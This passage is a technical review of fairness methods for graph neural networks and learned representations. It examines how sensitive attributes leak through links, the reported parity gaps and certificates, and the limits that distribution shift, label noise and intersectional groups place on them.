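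Small remnants of S in the features therefore matter much more on a graph. If cleaning reduced the original 69% to 55%, averaging over 100 neighbours would raise it to about 77%. Even features fully independent of S can produce a representation that depends on it. If every person has the feature 1 and the network adds up the neighbours' features, the result is each person's number of friends, which reveals something about S if one group has more friends than the other.

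Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, analyse the averaging step. If a share χ of the people in each average comes from the person's own group, averaging multiplies the difference between the groups' means by 2χ − 1. They conclude that bias shrinks as more neighbours come from the other group, but this holds only until χ falls to one half. Below that, the means move apart again in the opposite direction. Their bound also covers only the difference between the means, which averaging never increases. In the example, that difference falls from 1 to 0.6, and S becomes easier to guess only because the noise falls by a larger proportion.

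### Features, links and propagation

Information about S can come from a person's own features, from the pattern of links, or from neighbours' features through propagation. The pattern of links can be enough to infer S without any features. In the example, an attacker who knows the groups of someone's ten neighbours and guesses the majority group is right 98% of the time.

Dai and Wang's experiments give some idea of how much each route contributes. They compared three models. The first was a neural network given only a person's features. The second also received DeepWalk embeddings, which describe a person's position in the network of links but contain no features. The third was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network that averages over neighbours. The models predicted Pokec users' field of work and whether NBA players earned more than the median. The table shows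 parity gaps in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| | Features only | Features and link embeddings | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 (65.3%) | 6.9 (68.6%) | 9.9 (70.2%) |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 (63.1%) | 8.7 (66.3%) | 9.6 (70.5%) |
| NBA | 6.0 (63.6%) | 10.9 (66.1%) | 7.9 (71.2%) |

On Pokec-n, most of the increase appeared when the model was given people's positions in the network, before any feature propagation. On Pokec-z, propagation was associated with a further increase of about the same size. The GCN learns from the links in its own way, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of position and propagation.

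Dai and Wang also measured how well S itself could be predicted on Pokec-z. The AUC was 0.69 with features alone and 0.80 with a GCN that also used the links.

In several other common test datasets, the links don't represent relationships between people. German contains 1,000 bank clients, with gender as S; Credit contains 30,000 card users, with age as S; and Bail contains 18,876 defendants, with race as S. Researchers created the links in Credit and Bail by connecting similar records. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the links in Bail as based on similar demographics and criminal histories. Homophily is then partly a product of how the graph was built, so results on these datasets provide weaker evidence about friendships.

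### Adversaries and masks that account for propagation

Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, applies its fairness losses after propagation, so it can be used without knowing which route the information took. It combines an adversary on the final vectors with a penalty on the covariance between S and the predicted task label. It is designed for data in which few people have disclosed S (200 users in each Pokec sample), so a separate GCN first estimates S for everyone else.

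FairGNN reduced the GCN's parity gap from 9.9 to 0.9 points on Pokec-z, from 9.6 to 0.8 on Pokec-n and from 7.9 to 1.0 on NBA, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. On Pokec-z, removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty made the gap much larger, but still smaller than an ordinary GCN's.

Dai and Wang prove that estimated attributes are good enough if, among people with the same true S, the estimates are unrelated to the final vectors. They argue that this condition generally holds because the estimator and the encoder share no parameters. But both networks use the same features and links. A user whose friends mostly live in the other region is likely to get the wrong estimate, and the final vector reflects those same friends.

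Wang and colleagues designed FairVGNN to block the leak at the input. It learns a probability of keeping each feature and draws random masks from these probabilities. The graph network processes the masked features, and a discriminator predicts S from the network's output. Training adjusts the masks until the discriminator's output is close to 50/50, while another loss term discourages masking too much. The method also limits the first layer's weights on each feature in proportion to the probability of keeping it.

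Wang and colleagues' motivation was that a harmless-looking feature can become strongly correlated with S after propagation. To show this, they removed the four features most correlated with gender from the German data. The GCN's parity gap fell from 35.2 to 11.4 points when they ranked the features before propagation, and to 8.3 when they ranked them afterwards. However, the later ranking also reduced the gap from 8.3 to 6.6 in a network that ignores the links. Nothing can leak through propagation in that network, so at least some of the benefit must have another cause.

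The full method reduced the GCN's gap from 35.2 to 1.7 points on German and from 12.9 to 5.0 on Credit, but only from 7.4 to 6.5 on Bail.

### Separating the routes inside the representation

Other methods adapt the split representations described earlier. *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) introduces FairSAD, which moves S into its own component of the representation and then masks information correlated with S. *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (2024) argues that biases from different sources remain mixed together in most final embeddings. Its method, DAB-GNN, learns separate components for bias from features, bias from links, and a remaining "potential" bias. It amplifies each component to make it more distinct, then removes the differences between groups.

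Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, separate the routes before encoding. Their method, FairMIB, gives three encoders different versions of the graph:

- The feature view contains everyone's features and no links.
- The structural view contains the links but gives everyone identical features.
- The diffusion view contains features after propagation along the links.

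A compression penalty limits how much information each encoder keeps, and a contrastive loss pulls a person's three vectors together. As in Gupta and colleagues' method, the predictor also receives S during training.

The separation is imperfect for two reasons. First, the structural view starts message passing from identical features, so it can use little besides the number of links each person has and can't distinguish two separate circles of friends with the same pattern of links. Second, before propagation, the diffusion view multiplies each person's features by a weight, 1/e for people with S = 1 and 1/(1 − e) for the rest, where e is the estimated probability that someone with those features has S = 1. These weights are meant to balance the groups, but if e is 0.8, two people with identical features get different weights, 1.25 if S = 1 and 5 otherwise. The weighting can therefore add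 information about S, the same problem that He and colleagues found when orthogonalization used each person's S.

The predictions nevertheless had small parity gaps in Liu and colleagues' comparison (in points):

| | GCN | FairGNN | FairVGNN | DAB-GNN | FairMIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 6.94 | 6.90 | 6.53 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Credit | 12.53 | 12.64 | 5.02 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Pokec-n | 2.83 | 2.26 | 4.28 | 1.57 | 1.12 |

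They then removed one view at a time to see which route mattered.

| Parity gap | Full FairMIB | No feature view | No structural view | No diffusion view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 1.23 | 2.61 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Credit | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| Pokec-z | 0.69 | 1.37 | 3.33 | 1.19 |
| Pokec-n | 1.12 | 1.61 | 3.42 | 1.29 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the links are the main source of bias on Pokec, because the gap grew most when they removed the structural view. This inference is strange, because removing a view takes its information away from the predictor, so the gap should have shrunk if that information had been causing the bias. Including the structural view made FairMIB's predictions fairer, perhaps because the contrastive loss then had another vector to align. Dai and Wang's comparison is better evidence about where the bias comes from.

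The parity gaps are also hard to compare between papers. For an ordinary GCN on Pokec-n, Dai and Wang report a gap of 9.6 points, Liu and colleagues report 2.8, and other papers report values as low as 1.6. These papers use different numbers of features and training labels, and sometimes define the task label differently. A method that ends with a gap of 1 point could therefore have improved on the ordinary GCN by a lot or hardly at all.

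### Changing the links

Another approach is to change who is linked to whom. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, found that 46,134 of the 66,569 people in Pokec-n had no neighbour from the other region. Giving more weight to links between groups can't help these people, since they have no such links. Wo and colleagues instead replace each neighbour from a person's own group with the most similar person from the other group. This raised the average number of other-group neighbours from 0.73 to 8.13, about half of all neighbours.

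An even mix would cancel the group difference in the earlier example only if the new neighbours were typical of their group. Wo and colleagues instead choose neighbours whose features resemble those of the people they replace. If every match were perfect, the average over neighbours would be the same as before and would reveal just as much about S.

In their tests, the parity gap fell from 3.75 to 0.67 points and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. They present this as evidence that replacing neighbours works better than dropping links (a gap of 1.22) or masking features (1.69). But the same figures appear in their main results for three complete methods, which are their own (which also includes an adversary), the earlier NIFTY, and FairVGNN. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the links.

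*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) weakens selected links instead. Its method, SF-GNN, targets a link between two people in the same group if either person has many links or the link is part of a triangle of mutual links. During message passing, it drops each targeted link with probability p and otherwise multiplies its weight by γ. The training loss also penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions.

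This is a mild intervention on a graph as divided as Pokec-n. Even at the strongest settings tested, p = 0.3 and γ = 0.7, a targeted link keeps 49% of its weight on average. If every link within a group were targeted, those links would still carry about 91% of the total weight, down from 96%.

Lu and colleagues' ablation suggests that the choice of links matters little. The table shows parity gaps. Income is a dataset of census records, with race as the sensitive attribute S.

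| | NBA | German | Credit | Income | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SF-GNN | 2.29 | 3.12 | 1.48 | 3.38 | 1.11 |
| Same number of links, chosen at random | 7.43 | 2.12 | 1.18 | 3.25 | 1.06 |
| No filtering | 9.20 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 2.88 | 1.42 |
| No parity penalty | 6.54 | 4.47 | 8.91 | 21.84 | 0.57 |

Random filtering gave a slightly smaller gap than targeted filtering on four of the five datasets, and on three of those, no filtering gave an even smaller one. Targeted filtering clearly helped only on NBA, where the test set contains about 100 players. The parity penalty produced nearly all the gains on Credit and Income, though Lu and colleagues credit the gains partly to targeted filtering.

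### Fairness by approving almost everyone

A classifier that approves everyone has no parity gap and equal true-positive rates across groups. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several graph methods approved nearly everyone on the Credit dataset, where 78% of the labels are positive, as shown by their high false-positive rates.

| Method | Parity gap (points) | False-positive rate (%) |
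|---|---|---|
| GCN | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| FairVGNN | 3.1 | 90.7 |
| DAB-GNN | 1.6 | 78.4 |
| FairSIN | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| FairGSE | 5.1 | 41.5 |

FairSIN, a 2024 method that adds information from neighbours in the other group, was 77.9% accurate, compared with 75.7% for the GCN. Approving everyone would be right 78% of the time, so the problem can't be seen from accuracy alone. FairSIN's scores ranked people reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with the GCN's 0.74. A stricter threshold could therefore give useful decisions, but the small parity gap might widen.

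FairMIB appears to have the same problem. Its accuracy and F1 score on Credit (F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate) imply a false-positive rate of about 93%. On German, where 70% of clients have good credit, the reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with four training runs in which the model approved everyone and a fifth with a parity gap of 1.9 points. The average gap of 0.38 therefore doesn't show that FairMIB removed gender from the representation.

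Ye and colleagues' method learns a weight for every existing link. It favours links between groups and a more even spread of links within each group, while a contrastive loss keeps the vectors close to those from the original graph. On Credit, it reduced the parity gap by about two thirds without raising the false-positive rate. They also state a theorem that puts an upper limit on any classifier's false-positive rate, depending on how evenly the links are spread. The theorem can't be right as stated, because the limit for a perfectly even graph is below 50%, yet a classifier that approves everyone has a false-positive rate of 100% on any graph.

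### Training without labels for the attribute

FairGNN needs S for some people, and most of the other methods need it for everyone in the training data. Zhu and colleagues' method, Grad2Fair, doesn't use S for training at all. It relies on the observation that when a model makes mistakes, the gradients of its loss can differ between groups. Training has two stages:

1. A first model trains mostly on the people it is already most confident about, which strengthens any shortcuts it has learned.
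2. A second model trains on everyone, with extra weight on people the first model misclassified. The weight is larger if a small change in a person's features would change the first model's loss more.

With a GCN, this reduced the parity gap from 11.9 to 4.7 points on Credit and from 2.8 to 0.9 points on Pokec-n. Accuracy on Pokec-n fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. The Credit result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Fairwos, a method that first guesses a substitute for S, left a gap of 10.5 points on Credit and slightly increased the gap on Pokec-z, from 8.2 to 8.7 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to wrong guesses.

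The gradients don't always separate the groups, however. The gradients for men and women hardly overlapped on the German dataset, but those for the two regions in Pokec-z overlapped completely. Zhu and colleagues added the first stage to handle such cases, but left it out for the reported results on Credit and Pokec-n because the method did better without it. A user without labels for S couldn't measure the parity gap, so they couldn't use it to make that choice.

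### Attackers who can see the links

All the graph results above measure fairness by gaps in one classifier's predictions. The evaluations of FairGNN, FairVGNN, FairMIB, FairGSE, SF-GNN and Grad2Fair don't include a new attacker trained on the final vectors, so they don't establish that the representations are independent of S. FairGNN's gap on Pokec-z is 0.9 points. By Aalmoes and colleagues' formula, someone who sees only the decisions can therefore guess a user's region with a balanced accuracy of at most 50.5%, but this limit doesn't apply to someone who has the vectors. FairGNN and FairVGNN were also trained only against linear adversaries.

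A test on a graph should also give the attacker the links if the recipient will have them. An attacker can average the vectors of a person's neighbours, so a leak that is barely detectable in single vectors may become substantial, as in the example where 55% rose to 77%. The gain from averaging would be smaller after propagation, because the neighbours' vectors would then share some noise.

Removing S from the vectors can't protect it from a recipient who has the links and knows S for some of the people. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public, but a user who keeps their region private may have friends who don't. On Pokec, more than 95% of friendships are between people in the same region, so a recipient can usually guess a user's region from a friend's, and changing the encoder doesn't prevent this.

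## Does independence hold on new data, new tasks and with missing labels?

A representation can be independent of S in one population and depend on it in another. A bank that checks its encoder on last year's applicants will use it on next year's, perhaps at a different branch, and other departments will use the same vectors for unplanned tasks. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee fairness under every such change.

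### Changes in the population

Only a representation that gives everyone the same Z can guarantee parity in every population. If Z takes at least two values, a classifier can use it to approve some people and refuse others. Any such classifier either approves someone in group A and refuses someone in group B, or the reverse. In a population where half the people are just like the approved person and half are just like the refused person, its parity gap is 100 points. Adding noise to Z can shrink the gap, but removing it in every population requires Z to have the same distribution for every person.

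The population in this proof is unrealistic, but a mild change is enough to break independence. The high/middle/low code for the loan applicants is independent of the group, with 40% of each group coded high, 20% middle and 40% low. Suppose a new branch attracts more reliable applicants from group A, so that 75% of them repay instead of 60%, and nothing else changes. Now 50% of group A are coded high, 25% middle and 25% low. A bank that approves everyone coded high or middle approves 75% of A and 60% of B, a gap of 15 points, so the code no longer guarantees parity.

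The shift in each group's distribution of Z limits how much the largest possible parity gap can grow. If no region of Z gains or loses more than 15% of group A, and group B's distribution stays the same, this gap can grow by at most 15 points. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every population, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee limited to populations close to the original.

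Lechner and colleagues' loan example is less convincing. They imagine a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from the same groups. Parity compares the groups' approval rates, so it still holds when the ratio between the groups changes, apart from chance variation, if each group's applicants are still typical of that group. Parity can fail when different kinds of people apply from within each group, and they reasonably expect such changes between branches, loan sizes and dates.

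Conditional independence still holds after some changes that break plain independence. At the new branch, the repayment code Z = Y still satisfies equalized odds, although the parity gap it allows rises from 20 to 35 points. More generally, Z ⊥ S | Y still holds if only the share of repayers changes and the people with each label are otherwise like those in the original data. It can fail if the repayers themselves are different. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any non-constant classifier that is neither always right nor always wrong, there is a population in which the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates average at least 50 points.

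Adding new features to the data can do as much harm as adding new people. Lechner and colleagues also show that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair against a malicious user but allow the greatest possible unfairness when combined. For example, if one table holds the first 29 of the 30 coin flips from the section on attackers and another holds the last, nobody can learn anything about the group from either table until someone joins them.

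### Changes in the task

A second theorem, by Lechner and colleagues, covers the case where the population stays fixed and the task changes. If a representation Z allows perfect predictions of two different labels, and the groups' base rates differ for at least one of them, then some classifier on Z must violate equalized odds for one of the tasks.

Suppose the bank also wants to predict who will open a savings account, and that in both groups 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers will open one. A perfect predictor of savings satisfies equalized odds for repayment. But 240 of the 280 savers in group A repay (86%), compared with 160 of the 220 in group B (73%). If the bank used a perfect predictor of repayment to decide who gets a savings offer, the true-positive rates for savings would differ by 13 points between the groups.

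The proof follows from Bayes' rule. Within each group,

odds of repaying among savers = (P(saves | repays) / P(saves | doesn't repay)) × odds of repaying in the group.

Equalized odds for repayment makes the fraction the same in both groups, and equalized odds for savings does the same for the left-hand side. The groups' odds of repaying must then be equal too, which contradicts the assumption. Lechner and colleagues miss an exception when they say that the cases with zero probabilities work in the same way. If the second label is the exact opposite of the first, such as "defaults" instead of "repays", Z = Y satisfies every condition for both tasks.

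This theorem matters mainly for protection against malicious users. The classifier that violates equalized odds predicts the wrong label for its task, and a recipient who wanted accuracy would use the perfect predictor, which satisfies equalized odds. The theorem also assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks, which real representations rarely allow.

Transfer to a related task can work fairly well. In the test described earlier, Shkabrii and colleagues learned FairSplit's non-sensitive part for high cheekbones on CelebA and reused it to predict youth. They also ran this test on two other frozen image models. With CLIP ResNet-50, the new classifier's parity gap was 12.2 points, compared with 23.4 without FairSplit, and with DINOv2 it was 9.1, compared with 23.5. Average precision fell by 3.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. They had chosen the settings on a different image model, so the result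 doesn't depend on tuning for each one. But the photographs came from the same collection, and the new classifiers were linear and trained for accuracy. The test is therefore good evidence about well-meaning reuse on similar data, but little evidence about reuse by a recipient who wants to discriminate.

### Certificates for a known population

Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a certificate, an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the parity gap of any later classifier. Unlike Luo and colleagues' method, it doesn't assume that a trained network is the best possible attacker.

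They avoid that assumption by limiting the number of values Z can take. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same vector. Training chooses splits that make the task label as uniform as possible within cells while keeping the groups mixed. In one six-cell tree for predicting income, one cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

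With cells z₁, …, z_k, the best attacker guesses whichever group is more likely to produce each cell, and its balanced accuracy is

Σᵢ P(zᵢ) max{ P(A | zᵢ) / (2P(A)), P(B | zᵢ) / (2P(B)) }.

The largest possible parity gap is twice this minus 1. Jovanović and colleagues bound each unknown quantity on records with known S:

1. On the training data, they compute confidence limits for the groups' shares of the population.
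2. On separate validation data, they compute limits for the mix of groups in every cell at once.
3. On test data, they bound the average over cells, because the sample may contain too few people from the worst ones.

They divide the 5% chance of error among the three steps.

The certificate holds for any shape of data and any later classifier, but it needs many labelled people to be close to the true gap. The high/middle/low loan code has a true gap of zero, yet its calculated certificate is about 25 points with 1,000 applicants at each step and about 2 points with 100,000.

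Jovanović and colleagues report that the most accurate version of FARE was at most 1.5 points less accurate than a model trained on the original data. In an example with medical records and age as S, accuracy was 79.3%, the measured parity gap was 26.2 points and the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and the gap stayed below the bound for all of them. A regulator may still not be satisfied with a guarantee that allows a gap of 39 points.

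FARE's certificates were also loose when its representations were reused for five new medical tasks. Among versions with a measured gap of at most 20 points, the most accurate one for each task had a certificate between 48 and 73 points. With a 5-point limit, the certificates were 12 points on three tasks and 43 and 57 on the other two. FARE met the 5-point limit on all five tasks, while each of the three rival methods failed on at least one. However, the limited number of cells reduces accuracy. On one task with the 20-point limit, FARE reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best rival.

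This does not contradict Lechner and colleagues, because a FARE certificate holds only for new people from the same population as the sample. The old certificate would not apply at the new loan branch.

### Estimation error in erasers

Even if the population doesn't change, LEACE leaves some of the group difference in new records, as described earlier. He and colleagues give an approximate formula for the amount. They rescale the vectors so that each direction has a variance of about 1 within groups. If the eraser is fitted on n records, a share p of whom have S = 1, then the squared difference that remains in the population is approximately

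(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d is the number of dimensions. It comes from sampling error in the d − 1 directions that the eraser leaves alone, each of which contributes about 1 / (n p(1 − p)). The formula assumes that the original difference is large compared with this error. Under that assumption, the remainder doesn't depend on how different the groups were to begin with.

For normally distributed data, a linear attacker who knew the remaining direction would reach an AUC of Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For vectors with 768 dimensions, this gives:

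| Records used to fit the eraser | Equal groups | One group is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

He and colleagues treat such values as rough upper limits, since a real attacker also has to estimate the direction. The values match their CelebA results fairly well. With each eraser fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs, their linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people. The formula gives 0.55 for that many photographs if half the people have the attribute.

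### Samples that exaggerate the link between S and the task

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to tweets with increasingly skewed mixes of dialect and sentiment, including the 80/20 split from the earlier test of INLP. The more skewed the sample, the more sentiment accuracy fell as Obliviator removed dialect. They attribute this to bias in the estimate of HSIC.

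The skew itself would reduce accuracy under independence even if HSIC were estimated perfectly. With equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, an 80/20 split creates a base-rate gap of 60 percentage points, so any predictor fully independent of dialect must misclassify at least 30% of tweets with that mix. If the link between dialect and sentiment exists only in the sample, an eraser fitted on that sample removes information about sentiment that it could have kept in the real population.

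Small datasets are especially likely to contain such links by accident. Li and colleagues mention a set of brain scans in which the patients with HIV were significantly older than the comparison group, so a method that removes age may also remove signs of the disease. They also tested an extreme case, training on CelebA photographs of only blond women and non-blond men, and the bias-removal methods helped little. On new photographs with equal numbers of each combination of sex and hair colour, an ordinary model was 66.1% accurate at recognising blond hair, and the six bias-removal methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8%.

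### Missing and wrong labels for S

Shkabrii and colleagues tested how much FairSplit depends on labels for S by deleting or flipping some of them at random. The task was to predict attractiveness on CelebA, with sex as S. Images without an S label still contributed to the task loss but not to the terms that involve S. The table shows parity gaps in points, compared with a gap of 52.8 without FairSplit.

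| Share of labels affected | Missing | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 46.5 | not tested |

With 30% of labels missing, FairSplit kept more than two thirds of its improvement, but with 30% flipped it kept none.

Label noise makes FairSplit's penalty much weaker relative to the task loss, which explains part of the difference. If each label flips with probability q, the covariance between any function of Z and the recorded label is 1 − 2q times its covariance with the true label. HSIC adds up squared covariances, so flipping 30% of labels shrinks it to 0.4² = 16% of its former value. Shkabrii and colleagues left the loss weights unchanged, so a heavier penalty might have recovered some of the benefit.

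Random label flips don't change what an ideal method should aim for, because a Z that is independent of the recorded labels is also independent of the true ones, unless exactly half the labels flip. LEACE should be affected less than FairSplit, because the flips shorten the covariance vector without changing its direction, although the shorter vector is harder to estimate. Real errors are unlikely to be random. If an organisation guesses race from names or addresses, the errors will depend on other features, and the eraser may remove the wrong direction.

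Wrong group labels also invalidate certificates. With two groups of equal size and 10% of labels flipped, the parity gap between the recorded groups is 80% of the true gap. A certificate that limits the recorded gap to 10 points would then allow a true gap of up to 12.5 points.

### Several attributes and their intersections

Independence from each of several attributes doesn't imply independence from their combinations. Suppose a bank's applicants are equally divided among young women, older women, young men and older men. If the bank approves all the young women and older men but no one else, its approval rate is 50% for each sex and each age group, even though it rejects every older woman and every young man.

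To prevent this, a method can treat every combination as its own group. Five of the seven earlier methods that Shkabrii and colleagues compare with FairSplit can't handle more than two groups. On COMPAS, with four groups defined by sex and age, FairSplit reduced the largest parity gap between any two groups from 35.2 to 16.8 points, and average precision fell from 69.1 to 66.8. The gap at the worst threshold was still 32.9 points.

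The difficulty grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups, some with hardly any members. FairSplit's theoretical limit is inversely proportional to the share of the smallest group. FARE can certify several groups by checking every pair, but 1,024 groups form 523,776 pairs, and each certificate needs enough people from both groups in the cells.

A group's small share of the training data is less of a problem if the number of people is large. When Shkabrii and colleagues reduced one sex to 5% of the CelebA training photographs, which can still be thousands in a collection of that size, FairSplit's parity gap was 18.2 points, compared with 54.0 for ordinary training.

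### Organisations without labels for S

Most of these methods assume that someone has recorded S. A hospital has records of which patients had a chest tube, but a bank may have no record of its customers' race, and the law may restrict collecting it. He et al. note that a record of past treatment counts as health data under the EU's data protection law, so even an organisation that holds the labels may not be free to use them for a new purpose.

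An organisation could ask a sample of volunteers for S, fit an eraser on their records and apply it to everyone. The formula for estimation error suggests that the sample would have to be very large. With 1,000 volunteers in two equal groups and 768-dimensional vectors, the rough upper limit on a linear attacker's AUC after erasure is 0.89. Reducing that limit to 0.51 would take about 2.4 million volunteers. Using fewer dimensions would lower the number needed but would discard other information. The volunteers may also differ from the people who decline to answer, in which case independence among the volunteers might not hold for everyone else.
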